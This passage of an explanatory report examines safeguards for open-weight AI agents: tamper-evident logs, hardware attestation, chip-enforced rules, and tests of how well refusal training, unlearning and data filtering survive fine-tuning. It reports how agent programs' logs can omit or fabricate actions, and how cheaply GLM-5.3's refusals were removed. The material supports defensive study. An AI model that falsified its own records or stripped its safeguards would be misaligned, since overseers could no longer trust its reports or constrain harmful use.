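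Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections on a simulated log of 10,000 events. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried, but not at the final entry, which has no later entry to check it against. It never revealed a fork, in which someone keeps two consistent versions of the log and shows each to a different person. Adding batch hashes and publishing them on a blockchain revealed every change. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events, which is about how many the agent above would log in 50 days. Recording each event took about 48 millionths of a second.

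A blockchain is useful when two organisations in a dispute never agreed on whom to trust. Most private owners can use a timestamping service or an accountant instead. The outside party needs to be independent of the operator. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a log that the operator keeps within its own systems may reveal tampering, but others still have to trust the operator.

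### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain protects only the events that the agent program records. If the program never records an email that the agent sent to an unknown address, the chain will still pass verification.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that an agent program can write a false record that still passes verification. In 14 runs, they made aider, a coding agent program, leave the model's reply out of its record, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model never wrote. The program's own hash chain passed verification all 28 times. The team also had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

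Records can also lose events without any deception. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent program, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends several, the program rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that the records of 19 of 28 ordinary runs looked complete but were missing tool calls.

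Reading a log closely does not reliably show whether someone altered it. The researchers made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to identify the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. People deciding by majority in groups of three flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. When an owner asks a model to check a log for tampering, a clean result is only weak evidence that the log is intact.

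A second, independent record worked much better. Dai's team placed one logging program between the agent program and the model, and another where the agent program starts processes and changes files. They compared both logs with the agent program's own record, counting anything missing from that record as an omission and anything found only there as a fabrication or an alteration. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and its check for invented content flagged none of 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, that check flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added exceptions for text that agent programs legitimately write themselves, so it will probably need some adjustment for each agent program.

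An owner can build the same arrangement at home, since a local model usually runs as a separate server that the agent program contacts. A logging program placed between the two, and run under a separate user account, would show the owner what a faulty or hijacked agent program left out of its own log. An employer can send this second log to a machine the employee doesn't control.

Neither log convinces an outsider if the owner controls both. In one set of runs in the study, the company hosting the model kept its own copies of all 708 model calls, and these copies matched the independent log exactly. When the model runs on the owner's machine, no outside company holds such copies. The remaining outside evidence is the records of services the agent contacted, such as a mail provider's list of sent messages or a bank statement. Opening a private file or deleting a folder leaves no record outside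 the machine.

Some claims about what an agent did are easier to disprove than to confirm. Suppose the owner says that the agent emailed only existing customers in March. A mail provider's record showing that the agent emailed a stranger that month would disprove the claim. Finding no such record would confirm it only if the agent had no other way to send email. Zhao and colleagues prove in a simple mathematical model that if a forbidden action could have happened without changing any independent record, no reliable rule can conclude from those records that it did not happen. The network limits from the previous section make the log more convincing because they force all email through a service that keeps its own records, but an outsider would still have to believe that the limits were in place.

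### How hardware can show which program ran

Attestation can supply some of that evidence. It is a statement, signed by the hardware, about which software is running. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the computer's operating system cannot read or change. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this method to show that a guard had run alongside an agent. It works as follows:

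1. The platform's maker or operator holds a signing key that the machine's user cannot read, often inside the chip itself.
2. The hardware loads the agent program's guard code into the protected area and computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
3. The code runs the agent with the guard switched on, then hashes the user's request together with the final answer.
4. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement and the second hash.
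5. The person checking it verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the hash of the published guard code, and compares the second hash with the request and answer they have.

If everything matches, that code handled that request and produced that answer. The agent's instructions can stay private because they enter the protected area only after the measurement.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on a rented Amazon server. They altered the guard's code ten times, the signed document 100 times and the answer 100 times, and the checks caught every change. The protected area slowed the guard and the agent by 25% to 38%, and each signature added a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for one that could run the agent without protection.

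A valid proof does not mean that the guard judged well. In the experiment, the content guard, Llama Guard 3 8B, caught only 54% of the unsafe items, and 41% of its warnings were wrong. An owner trying to evade a published guard can also study its code and search for wording that it accepts. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the proof as a proof of safety.

The guard model also ran outside the protected area, on another company's servers. The signed code specified which service to call and what to send, but the person checking the proof still had to trust that service. An offline agent would need to run the guard model, and ideally the main model, inside the protected hardware. Even then, the proof would cover only one request on one machine, so it could not show that the owner didn't run a second copy of the agent without a guard.

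But attestation could help with missing log entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a system that runs the program that carries out tool calls in a protected area, so that an outsider could check that it was a version that logs every call.

### What ordinary computers can attest

A large model runs mainly on a graphics card, so protecting only the processor leaves the model exposed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends the protection to the card. The processor isolates a virtual machine, the card starts in a protected mode, and the hardware encrypts the link between them. Someone checking remotely receives signed reports from the processor and the card. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the checking software confirms that the card's certificates are genuine, then checks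 the signature on the card's report, and finally compares the measurements of the card's built-in software with a list of approved values.

Few private owners have hardware that can do this. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the equipment the company has validated for running protected software containers. The list includes data-centre cards such as the H100 and B200 and a server version of the RTX Pro 6000, all paired with server processors, but no GeForce gaming cards. Even NVIDIA's small desktop AI computer, the DGX Spark, lacks the feature, according to a reply on the company's developer forum (*Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*). Intel once offered protected areas on consumer processors through SGX, but it has discontinued the consumer version (*TEE Anchor*, 2026).

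Ordinary computers can offer weaker proof. Many contain a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, which can record how the machine started and how it is configured, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains. An employer could use this record to check that a laptop started the approved operating system with the guard installed. But the record does not tie a particular answer to a particular model and guard.

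Phones and small devices may eventually do better. In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) put an agent program, its model and the apps it uses into separate protected areas, each with its own attestation. This was less than 5.15% slower than running them as ordinary programs. However, they used a prototype on a hobbyist circuit board, because no company yet sells a device with the Arm technology the design needs.

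All these guarantees also depend on the hardware staying intact. *πCreds* (2026) notes that chip makers do not promise to resist physical attacks, which can make attestation worthless.

Attestation is more convincing from a rented server in a guarded data centre than from a home computer, because the owner always has physical access to a machine at home. It suits a business that wants to reassure customers and is willing to rent or buy the right equipment. An owner with something to hide can decline to provide attestation.

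### Locking a model to particular hardware

A developer could make attestation a condition of using the model by distributing the weights encrypted and sending the key only to hardware that proves it is running approved software. The guard could then share the protected area with the model, so that the owner could not remove the guard without losing the model. Abdollahi and colleagues use a similar procedure to protect suppliers' secrets, in which each supplier checks the protected area on the user's device before sending its model or code there.

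*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) uses the term "hard locking" for tying a model to specific hardware so that it will not run anywhere else. Soft locking only makes the model slower or less efficient on other hardware, for example by storing its parameters in a number format that few chips handle well. Soft locking may discourage a business from copying a model, but a criminal who is willing to wait can still use a slow copy.

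Another approach is to run most of the model on the owner's device and keep some layers on the developer's server, so the developer can refuse service to anyone who misuses the model. Each new token then requires a trip over the network. At the 90 tokens a second that Bartlett measured on a used gaming card, each token takes about 11 milliseconds. Adding a 50-millisecond round trip would cut the speed to about 16 tokens a second, and the agent would stop whenever the connection failed. The split is also not secure, because Casper and colleagues found that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model, and that nobody yet knows how much of a large model a developer must hold back to make reconstruction expensive.

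Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, which would remove the need to trust the owner's hardware. The developer could publish an encrypted model that only the developer can prepare inputs for, so every request would have to go through the developer first. But according to Casper and colleagues' March 2026 review, current methods are practical only for models with up to tens of millions of parameters. Qwen 3.8 27B is hundreds of times larger.

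With any of these methods, the model is no longer open-weight, because the owner cannot run all of it independently. This removes much of the reason for choosing a downloaded model. Volunteers cannot quantise it to fit a smaller card, outside researchers cannot freely examine or retrain it, and it may stop working if the developer closes. Casper and colleagues treat locked and split models as possible intermediate steps, which let a developer watch how people use a model before deciding whether to release it in full. That is a sensible use for them, but it does nothing about models that are already public, and it ends once the full weights are out.

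### Safety checks enforced by graphics cards

A chip that enforced rules itself could in principle restrict any model, including one whose weights are already public. The most detailed proposal is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. It proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. The second processor could sign statements about what the chip had done and enforce rules, for instance by letting the chip run a powerful model only with particular safeguards attached. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its keys. The report also suggests that the chip could stop working unless it installed an update every few months.

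No such device exists, and its designers expect development to take years. They also concede it could control only the most powerful systems, because determined people will always find some hardware without it. A harmful task may be impossible to recognise from the calculation alone. For example, when a model searches a program for security flaws, the chip cannot detect whether its owner wants to repair or exploit them.

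A simpler rule would have the card load only models on an approved list. But quantising a model changes its hash, just as removing its safeguards does. The list would therefore block volunteers' compressed copies and researchers' modified versions along with the dangerous ones, unless someone examined each of them. Cards already sold would still run any model unless an update added the restriction.

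NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that its graphics cards do not and should not allow remote control, pointing to their use in medical scanners and air-traffic systems. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling unrestricted chips, but remote control is a real risk, since anyone who stole or misused the key that authorises updates could stop many hospitals' computers at once.

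Legislators have so far concentrated on where chips are. The US Chip Security Act, which in mid-November 2026 was one of three such bills under consideration for the annual defence bill, would require location checks on advanced AI chips to prevent smuggling to China. The industry association to which NVIDIA belongs called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed this. The text that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* covers whether exported chips have been diverted to a prohibited destination, but not which models the chips run.

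Checking what a chip computes, rather than only where it is, would give whoever controls the checks far more power over the chip's owner. A processor that inspects every calculation for dangerous models could also look for banned political material or report which files a lawyer's agent was reading. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a "significant potential for abuse" and suggest requiring several major states to approve each rule, or limiting the device to verification with no power to block anything. Requiring approval from several states protects those states from one another, but it offers less protection to a citizen whose government and its rivals all want the same information.

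The trade-off looks poor for gaming cards and laptops. Owners would give up privacy and the ability to work offline, while a criminal could keep running a model like Qwen 3.8 27B on an older card. The case is stronger for large data-centre chips, because they run the most capable models, there are fewer buildings to inspect, and much of the attestation hardware is already in place. Even so, the operator should be able to see exactly what the chip reports and to whom.

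## Testing whether a model's own safeguards survive modification

A developer cannot control the owner's hardware but can decide what goes into the model file the owner downloads. If the model itself declines harmful tasks, or never learned how to do them, the owner has no separate safety program to delete but can still alter the model's weights. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings after release, in this case to remove safeguards. Tamper resistance is how much effort, data and money it takes to do this without ruining the model.

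Casper and colleagues argue that no safeguard of this kind is permanent, because someone can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training on enough data. A developer can only hope to make removal difficult, so a useful test measures how much training and data removal takes rather than whether it is possible.

### Filters beside the model and safeguards inside it

Some bundled safeguards are separate programs that an owner can leave out, so they have no tamper resistance to measure. One example is Mistral's Shieldstral, which The Next Web describes as a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language.

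Safeguards in the weights are harder to remove because they are part of the same numbers that make the model useful. The most common safeguard of this kind is refusal training. After the model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, or on pairs of answers in which the refusal is marked as better. The model learns to decline, but it keeps the knowledge it would need to comply. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote earlier research that describes such training as a thin "wrapper" around the model's abilities.

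Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples, can easily break the model's refusals. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports that refusal safeguards broke down after only a handful of steps.

Unlearning tries to erase the knowledge as well. In one version, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model further so that its activations on ordinary text stay the same but its activations on dangerous text turn in an unrelated direction. This scrambles the model's processing of the dangerous text. The erasure is often shallow. In the tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, an unprotected model answered 70.5% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. One of the simpler safeguards they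 used for comparison cut the score to 33.2%, but the average after tampering was 60.1%.

Two other approaches are meant to make the protection last. Tamper-resistant training simulates attacks during training so that the model becomes harder to change. Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the training text so that there is no hidden knowledge to recover. Both leave the model open-weight, unlike hardware locks that tie a model to approved machines.

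Owners can also weaken these safeguards by accident. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that fine-tuning on harmless data can destabilise a model's refusals. For example, a firm that fine-tunes an agent on its invoices may end up with one that refuses requests less often. Nakka's team warned that quantising a model can have the same effect.

An honest owner should therefore test the version that will run. One way is to run a fixed set of requests the model should decline, and another it should accept, before and after every change. The sets need to be fairly large, because a fall in refusals from 95% to 88% could be chance with 100 requests but very probably isn't with 400.

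### TAR: training against simulated tampering

In 2024 Tamirisa's team published TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which it presented as the first safeguard for language models with strong resistance to many kinds of tampering. Training works as follows:

1. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning.
2. The training program simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model to remove that safeguard.
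3. It measures how unsafe the attacked version has become.
4. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less.
5. It also penalises any loss of ordinary ability, then repeats the process with other simulated attacks.

The mathematical objective combines the two aims:

minimise a × average of S(attack(θ)) + b × R(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is those weights after a simulated attack. S is low when the attacked model stays safe, and the average is over many attacks. R is low when the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to the original model's. The numbers a and b set the balance between safety and usefulness.

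The choice of S mattered a great deal. When the researchers tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible, the model learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the simulated attacker then quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked model would spread its predictions over many possible next words. This eventually held the attacker back throughout each simulated attack.

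The researchers tested TAR on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous. The researchers ran up to 28 different attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps. They assumed that no attacker would spend a large fraction of the cost of the original training, since such an attacker could instead train a model without safeguards. TAR was far more resistant than 12 other safeguards at similar levels of general ability.

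These tests were demanding for 2024, and many of the attacks were not used in training. But the same people designed the defence and chose the attacks. They added some attacks after finding that these broke earlier versions of the method. This is good practice, although it also means they built the final version knowing it would be tested against those attacks.

Other researchers later got worse results with TAR. In two studies cited by O'Brien and colleagues, models trained with it resisted fine-tuning poorly, wrote less fluently and lost abilities unrelated to the dangerous topics. O'Brien and colleagues did not compare their own method against TAR, partly because it was expensive to run and hard to set up correctly.

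TAR is typical of defences against fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues cite Casper's March 2026 review, which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas independent testing puts the state of the art at only several hundred. Outside testers have no reason to limit themselves to the attacks the developer thought of. Until someone outside the team has tried to break a defence, its claimed resistance is best read as an upper limit.

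### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien's team, from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, took the other approach and filtered the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had tried to remove any biology that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter has two stages. In the first, a simple program searched every training document for technical terms that a language model had listed from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the full version of the filter, the rest went to a small text classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, which judged whether a document was about the dangerous topics or only used some of the same words.

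Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computing used to train a model. The whole filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 data-centre graphics cards, or roughly 2,900 card-hours. Filtering needs so little computing because the word search, which runs on ordinary processors, handles most of the text.

The researchers compared two filters. The stricter one used no classifier and discarded every document the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of the main training set. The milder one used the classifier only for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Both filters therefore discarded a lot of harmless science, as Casper also notes in a review. Every model trained on the same amount of text, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside the filtered topics.

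The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. This makes sense because fine-tuning has to teach the subject to a model that has never read about it, but only has to stop a model trained to refuse from refusing.

Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text that each model was first trained on, so an attacker who can gather the right documents could train on much more. The result also comes from the team that built the filter, so it deserves the same caution as TAR's until others have tested it.

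It is also unclear how well the method would work on the models people use for agents. Even the unfiltered model reached only about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, because the researchers stopped training there to save computing for other experiments. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, need more thorough filtering. A capable model might also work out missing facts from harmless material that the filter let through. A separate study found that a form of filtering used on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It is hard to say what went wrong, because developers often do not publish how much data they removed.

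Filtering's most serious weakness in an agent is that the prompt can supply the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. An agent with a browser can look up what its training left out, and an offline agent can read papers its owner has saved. Circuit breaking gave some added protection against supplied information, but none of the defences the team tested withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Filtering is therefore most useful against someone who does not know what to look for or cannot get it.

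Filtering also doesn't suit every kind of harm. Casper's review concludes that it works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does not durably stop a model from being toxic or make it refuse harmful requests, and it has failed on narrower scientific topics. Hacking is especially hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company that wants to sell a model for security work is unlikely to leave security out of its training.

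### What a tampering test should report

A claim such as "resists 5,000 steps" leaves out most of what a reader needs. Steps differ in size, and 5,000 steps on a small model may cost less than 500 on a large one. The tester should also report the computing time and its price, the staff hours, and the amount of data and how hard it was to obtain. These totals should include failed attempts, since an attacker who did not know which method would work would have to make them too.

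The tester then has to measure what the attacker gained. The refusal rate alone can mislead, because a model damaged by the attack may comply with every request but be unable to carry out any of them. A report needs separate measures of compliance, ability at harmful tasks and general ability, each taken several times during the attack.

Suppose a developer combines refusal training with filtered training data, and a tester fine-tunes the model to undo both. The figures below are invented.

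| Steps | Harmful requests refused | Questions on the filtered topic answered correctly | General questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 27% | 66% |
| 100 | 40% | 27% | 66% |
| 500 | 5% | 29% | 65% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 34% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 52% | 48% |

The intermediate rows show that the refusals had almost gone by step 500, while most of the missing knowledge came back only after step 2,000, when the model was also losing more than a quarter of its general ability. The full table therefore indicates that the refusals need work and that the filter works reasonably well. A tester who looked only at the first and last rows would conclude that both safeguards had failed, and one who stopped at step 500 would think the filter was almost perfect.

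Fine-tuning is only one kind of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that safeguards built to resist it still break easily under changes that require fewer resources. A test that only retrains the model would miss this weakness. The tester can publish the outcome of each kind of change and how many resources it required, while giving the working details only to the developer.

### TamperTest: scoring the whole course of an attack

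Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, turned the idea of following an attack from start to finish into a single score. They tested models every 100 steps during 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning and multiplied two numbers each time:

score at a given step = safety × general ability

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong. General ability is its average accuracy on three standard knowledge and reasoning tests. Each score is the product of the two, so a model that is safe but has little general ability still scores low. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the curve of these scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

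A before-and-after test can't distinguish a model whose safety collapses early in modification from one whose safety collapses late. For example, two imaginary models could both start with a safety of 0.7 and end at 0.3, while their general ability stays at 0.6. If safety collapses after step 400 in the first model but by step 100 in the second, their overall scores are about 0.40 and 0.20.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models, including three versions of Llama 3 8B with different tamper defences. One defence, latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's activations during training to bring out bad behaviour and trains the model not to produce it. The table shows the three defended models and some of the ordinary ones.

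| Model | Added tamper defence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | None | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

TAR ranked last of the eleven. (The paper's text gives its score as 0.161, but this would not change the ranking.) Its safety over the whole attack was very high, at 0.917, but its general ability was only 0.144. Random guessing on four-option questions gets about 75% wrong, so a model that gets 92% wrong has probably stopped giving usable answers. The attack had not restored dangerous knowledge, but the model had little ability left for any use, harmful or not.

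The other results are less informative than the ranking suggests. The best defended model beat the undefended Llama 3.1 8B by 0.005, but each set had only 100 questions, so chance could move a model's accuracy by about five percentage points. The two models are also different releases. The score also depends on how much biology a model knew to begin with. A model with no safeguards that answers 30% of the biology questions and 50% of the general ones correctly starts at 0.35, close to the top of the table. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3 may rank first because of its carefully constructed training data, which would fit the findings of Deep Ignorance, but they did not test this.

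### TamperBench: searching for the worst case

In TamperBench, Hossain's team looked for the most damage an attacker could do. They tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and ran some further tests on models of 32 and 70 billion. Five of the 21 are versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had fitted with tamper defences. These defences are TAR, latent adversarial training, circuit breaking, an extension of circuit breaking called CRL, and ReFAT, which trains the model while simulating the removal of its refusals.

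The researchers subjected each model to nine tampering attacks, including fine-tuning on harmless data to simulate accidental weakening of its safeguards. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack and kept the one that made the model most harmful. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer was. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

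All 21 models had at least one weak point, with a worst result above 0.74 for each model, whatever its family, size or added defence. The limit on lost ability makes this more convincing, because the altered models still worked. Without the limit, some models looked even more harmful but may have lost the skills needed to give real help.

TamperBench reports both the average and the worst result across the malicious attacks. The average roughly indicates how much searching an attacker would have to do. The worst result matters more once a model is public, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

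The findings give developers little reliable guidance. Ordinary safety training seemed to make one of the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families more resistant to tampering and the other less, so it is not a general remedy. Hossain and colleagues named a method called Triplet as a leading defence in their February 2026 abstract, but in the version for an August conference they concluded that current defences largely fail under a systematic search.

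TamperBench measured whether models refuse, so its results are not evidence against data filtering, which targets what models know. But together with TamperTest, it does provide evidence against TAR. The defended model was still vulnerable when the tester looked for the worst case, and it barely functioned in a test that tracked its general ability.

### What it cost to remove GLM-5.3's refusals

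Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the best open-weight ones. In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported results for GLM-5.3, a model near the frontier. After they altered it, it refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%. Its performance on science questions did not drop.

Removing the model's refusals took about 2,200 graphics-card hours and cost roughly $4,400, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a team with previous experience would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. At AISI's estimated price, $1,200 would pay for about 26 full-length attacks on its simulated corporate network with the earlier GLM-5.2. Removing the refusals is therefore a minor expense for anyone planning to run such a model at scale.

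The figures exclude the cost of the skilled staff who did the work, which may be the larger expense for a beginner. Science questions test knowledge, so the modified model may still have lost some skill at long agent tasks. But nothing in the result suggests that the safeguards would delay a competent attacker for long.

Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks in August to test and improve its safety controls. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Fasano's team nonetheless wrote that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk points out that both accounts can be true, since whatever Z.ai added in those two weeks could be removed.

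The experiment is worth repeating independently because Anthropic has a commercial interest, especially since it also asked governments in its report to test the successors of GLM-5.3, a cheaper competitor. But that interest casts little doubt on the basic result, which agrees with TamperBench and with research from before GLM-5.3 existed.

Groups without Anthropic's interest in the matter had already found weak safeguards in GLM-5.2. The model refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, The Next Web reports. Dual-use biology could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks. CAISI found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology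 questions than the American models did. This implies that it blocked some, so SaferAI's finding of no refusals probably depends in part on the tasks it chose.

SaferAI's result concerns a different problem from Anthropic's. No one needs to tamper with a model that already complies with harmful requests, and a developer could score perfectly on "refusals lost" by shipping a model that never refused. A report on tamper resistance should therefore begin with how the unaltered model behaves. Even a model that behaves well unaltered may lose its safeguards once modified. CAISI warned alongside its own tests that owners who host an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

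### Whether a higher cost helps when copies are free

Once one person removes a safeguard, everyone else can download the altered model. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. If 1,000 people use a copy that cost $1,200 to make, that is $1.20 per user, and the person who made it may well have paid the full amount. A defence that doubled or tripled the cost of making the copy would therefore make almost no difference to the people who download it.

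Making safeguards much more expensive to remove would reduce the chance that free copies of an altered model circulate, but would not rule it out. Some volunteers will spend $1,200 on altering a model and give it away. Far fewer would spend $1 million, and a criminal group that did would have reason to keep the model to itself or sell it. The model could still leak, or a wealthy sponsor could publish it. The important figure is the lowest cost to anyone willing to share the altered model, and present defences do not raise that cost nearly enough.

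Delaying removal also has some value, because someone has to repeat the work for each new model. A safeguard that took another three months to remove would give defenders useful extra time before open models catch up with closed ones, but the one in GLM-5.3 added a few days at most.

One person can tamper with a model and share it with many users, but they all get the same damaged model. A defence that forced an attacker to ruin the model's other abilities would therefore still be useful even if copies were free. Developers of tamper defences have pursued this goal since TAR, but it remains far off. Every model TamperBench tested could be made harmful within the benchmark's 10% limit on lost general ability.

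Data filtering seems the most worthwhile safeguard. It adds less than 1% to the cost of training, and undoing it requires suitable documents and perhaps some expertise, whereas someone who knows nothing about biology can alter a model so that it stops refusing. Once someone has restored the filtered knowledge, though, the resulting model is as easy to copy as any other.

Ordinary refusal training is useful even if an expert could remove it. Many owners never alter the model they download, and a child or employee without the administrator's password cannot replace the model on a supervised machine.

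These results do not settle whether a developer should publish a dangerous model. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open systems which stop one attack can help fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The tampering results should shift this debate to the model without its refusals. If anyone with a few thousand dollars can remove them, publishing the weights in effect releases that version, so the developer should test it before deciding whether to publish.

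## Detecting misuse from outside the machine

When an owner is hostile or absent, any warning has to come from outside the machine. The table lists the possible observers, starting with the hub that supplied the model and ending with the victim.

| Observer | What it can see | What this cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Which models people upload, and which accounts or internet addresses download them | What anyone does with a copy, or whom they pass it to |
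| Company renting out computing power | The customer's payment details, the hardware and the hours of use | Usually the purpose of the work, and nothing about machines at home |
| Internet provider | Which addresses a machine contacts, when, and how much data it sends | The content of encrypted traffic, or whether a person or an agent sent it |
| Website or online service | The account, and each action taken through it | Which model chose the actions, and what the agent does elsewhere |
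| Victim | The message, theft or damage | Often, whether AI played any part |

The hub sees activity that looks ordinary, long before any harm. The victim sees the harm but little of what led to it.

### Counting altered models on hubs

In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper estimated that about 7,000 openly available models have had their safeguards deliberately removed. The figure came from searching Hugging Face for two words that uploaders use to advertise such models.

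The newest count is larger and more careful. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face with 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and added everything published by 15 known producers. This gave 17,727 candidates dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 then rejected 30% as irrelevant, leaving 12,360.

That is a count of web pages, not distinct models. Only 3,471 are original altered models. Another 8,164 are compressed copies of altered models, 547 are blends of several models, and 178 are training datasets. No person checked the sorting, so the error rate is unknown. The search also missed other hubs, private collections and any altered model whose uploader did not say it was altered.

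Comparing counts made with different methods does not reveal a trend. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already gathered 17,104 models, but that was everything the searches returned, before the team checked which ones lacked safeguards. Comparing months within a single study is safer. 10a Labs found that producers published about 89 original altered models a month until November 2025. The rate then rose to about 338 a month, after someone released a tool that automates the alterations.

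A hub can delete what it finds, but this does little once copies exist. One account that had published 936 compressed copies is no longer on Hugging Face, but copies made by other people remain. That account and two others had produced 52% of all the compressed copies, so 10a Labs expects action against a few such accounts to reduce the supply more than action against the many original producers. The effect might not last, because compressing a model takes little skill and someone else could take over.

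None of this shows how people use the models. To learn more about this, 10a Labs also searched the code-hosting site GitHub and found 1,643 applications built to work with altered models. GPT-5 and similar tools can sort such projects by their descriptions, and the team judged a quarter of them explicitly malicious. The rest could serve good or bad purposes. The publication of a program is not evidence that anyone has used it on a victim.

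### Rented hardware and internet connections

A company that rents out graphics cards knows who pays and for how many hours. It could notice a stolen payment card or a customer on a sanctions list. Judging the work itself is harder because, from the outside, a job that removes a model's refusals looks like one that adapts a model to a business's own documents. To tell them apart, the company would have to inspect its customers' data, which protected hardware can prevent. It also cannot see someone running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop.

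An internet provider can see that a home computer downloaded 17 GB from a model hub, but encryption hides which file it was. After that, the model can run offline. If the agent visits websites, its encrypted traffic looks much like a person's browsing. The timing of that traffic might reveal some agents, but a provider would have to monitor every customer's connection to look for them.

### Model servers left open to the internet

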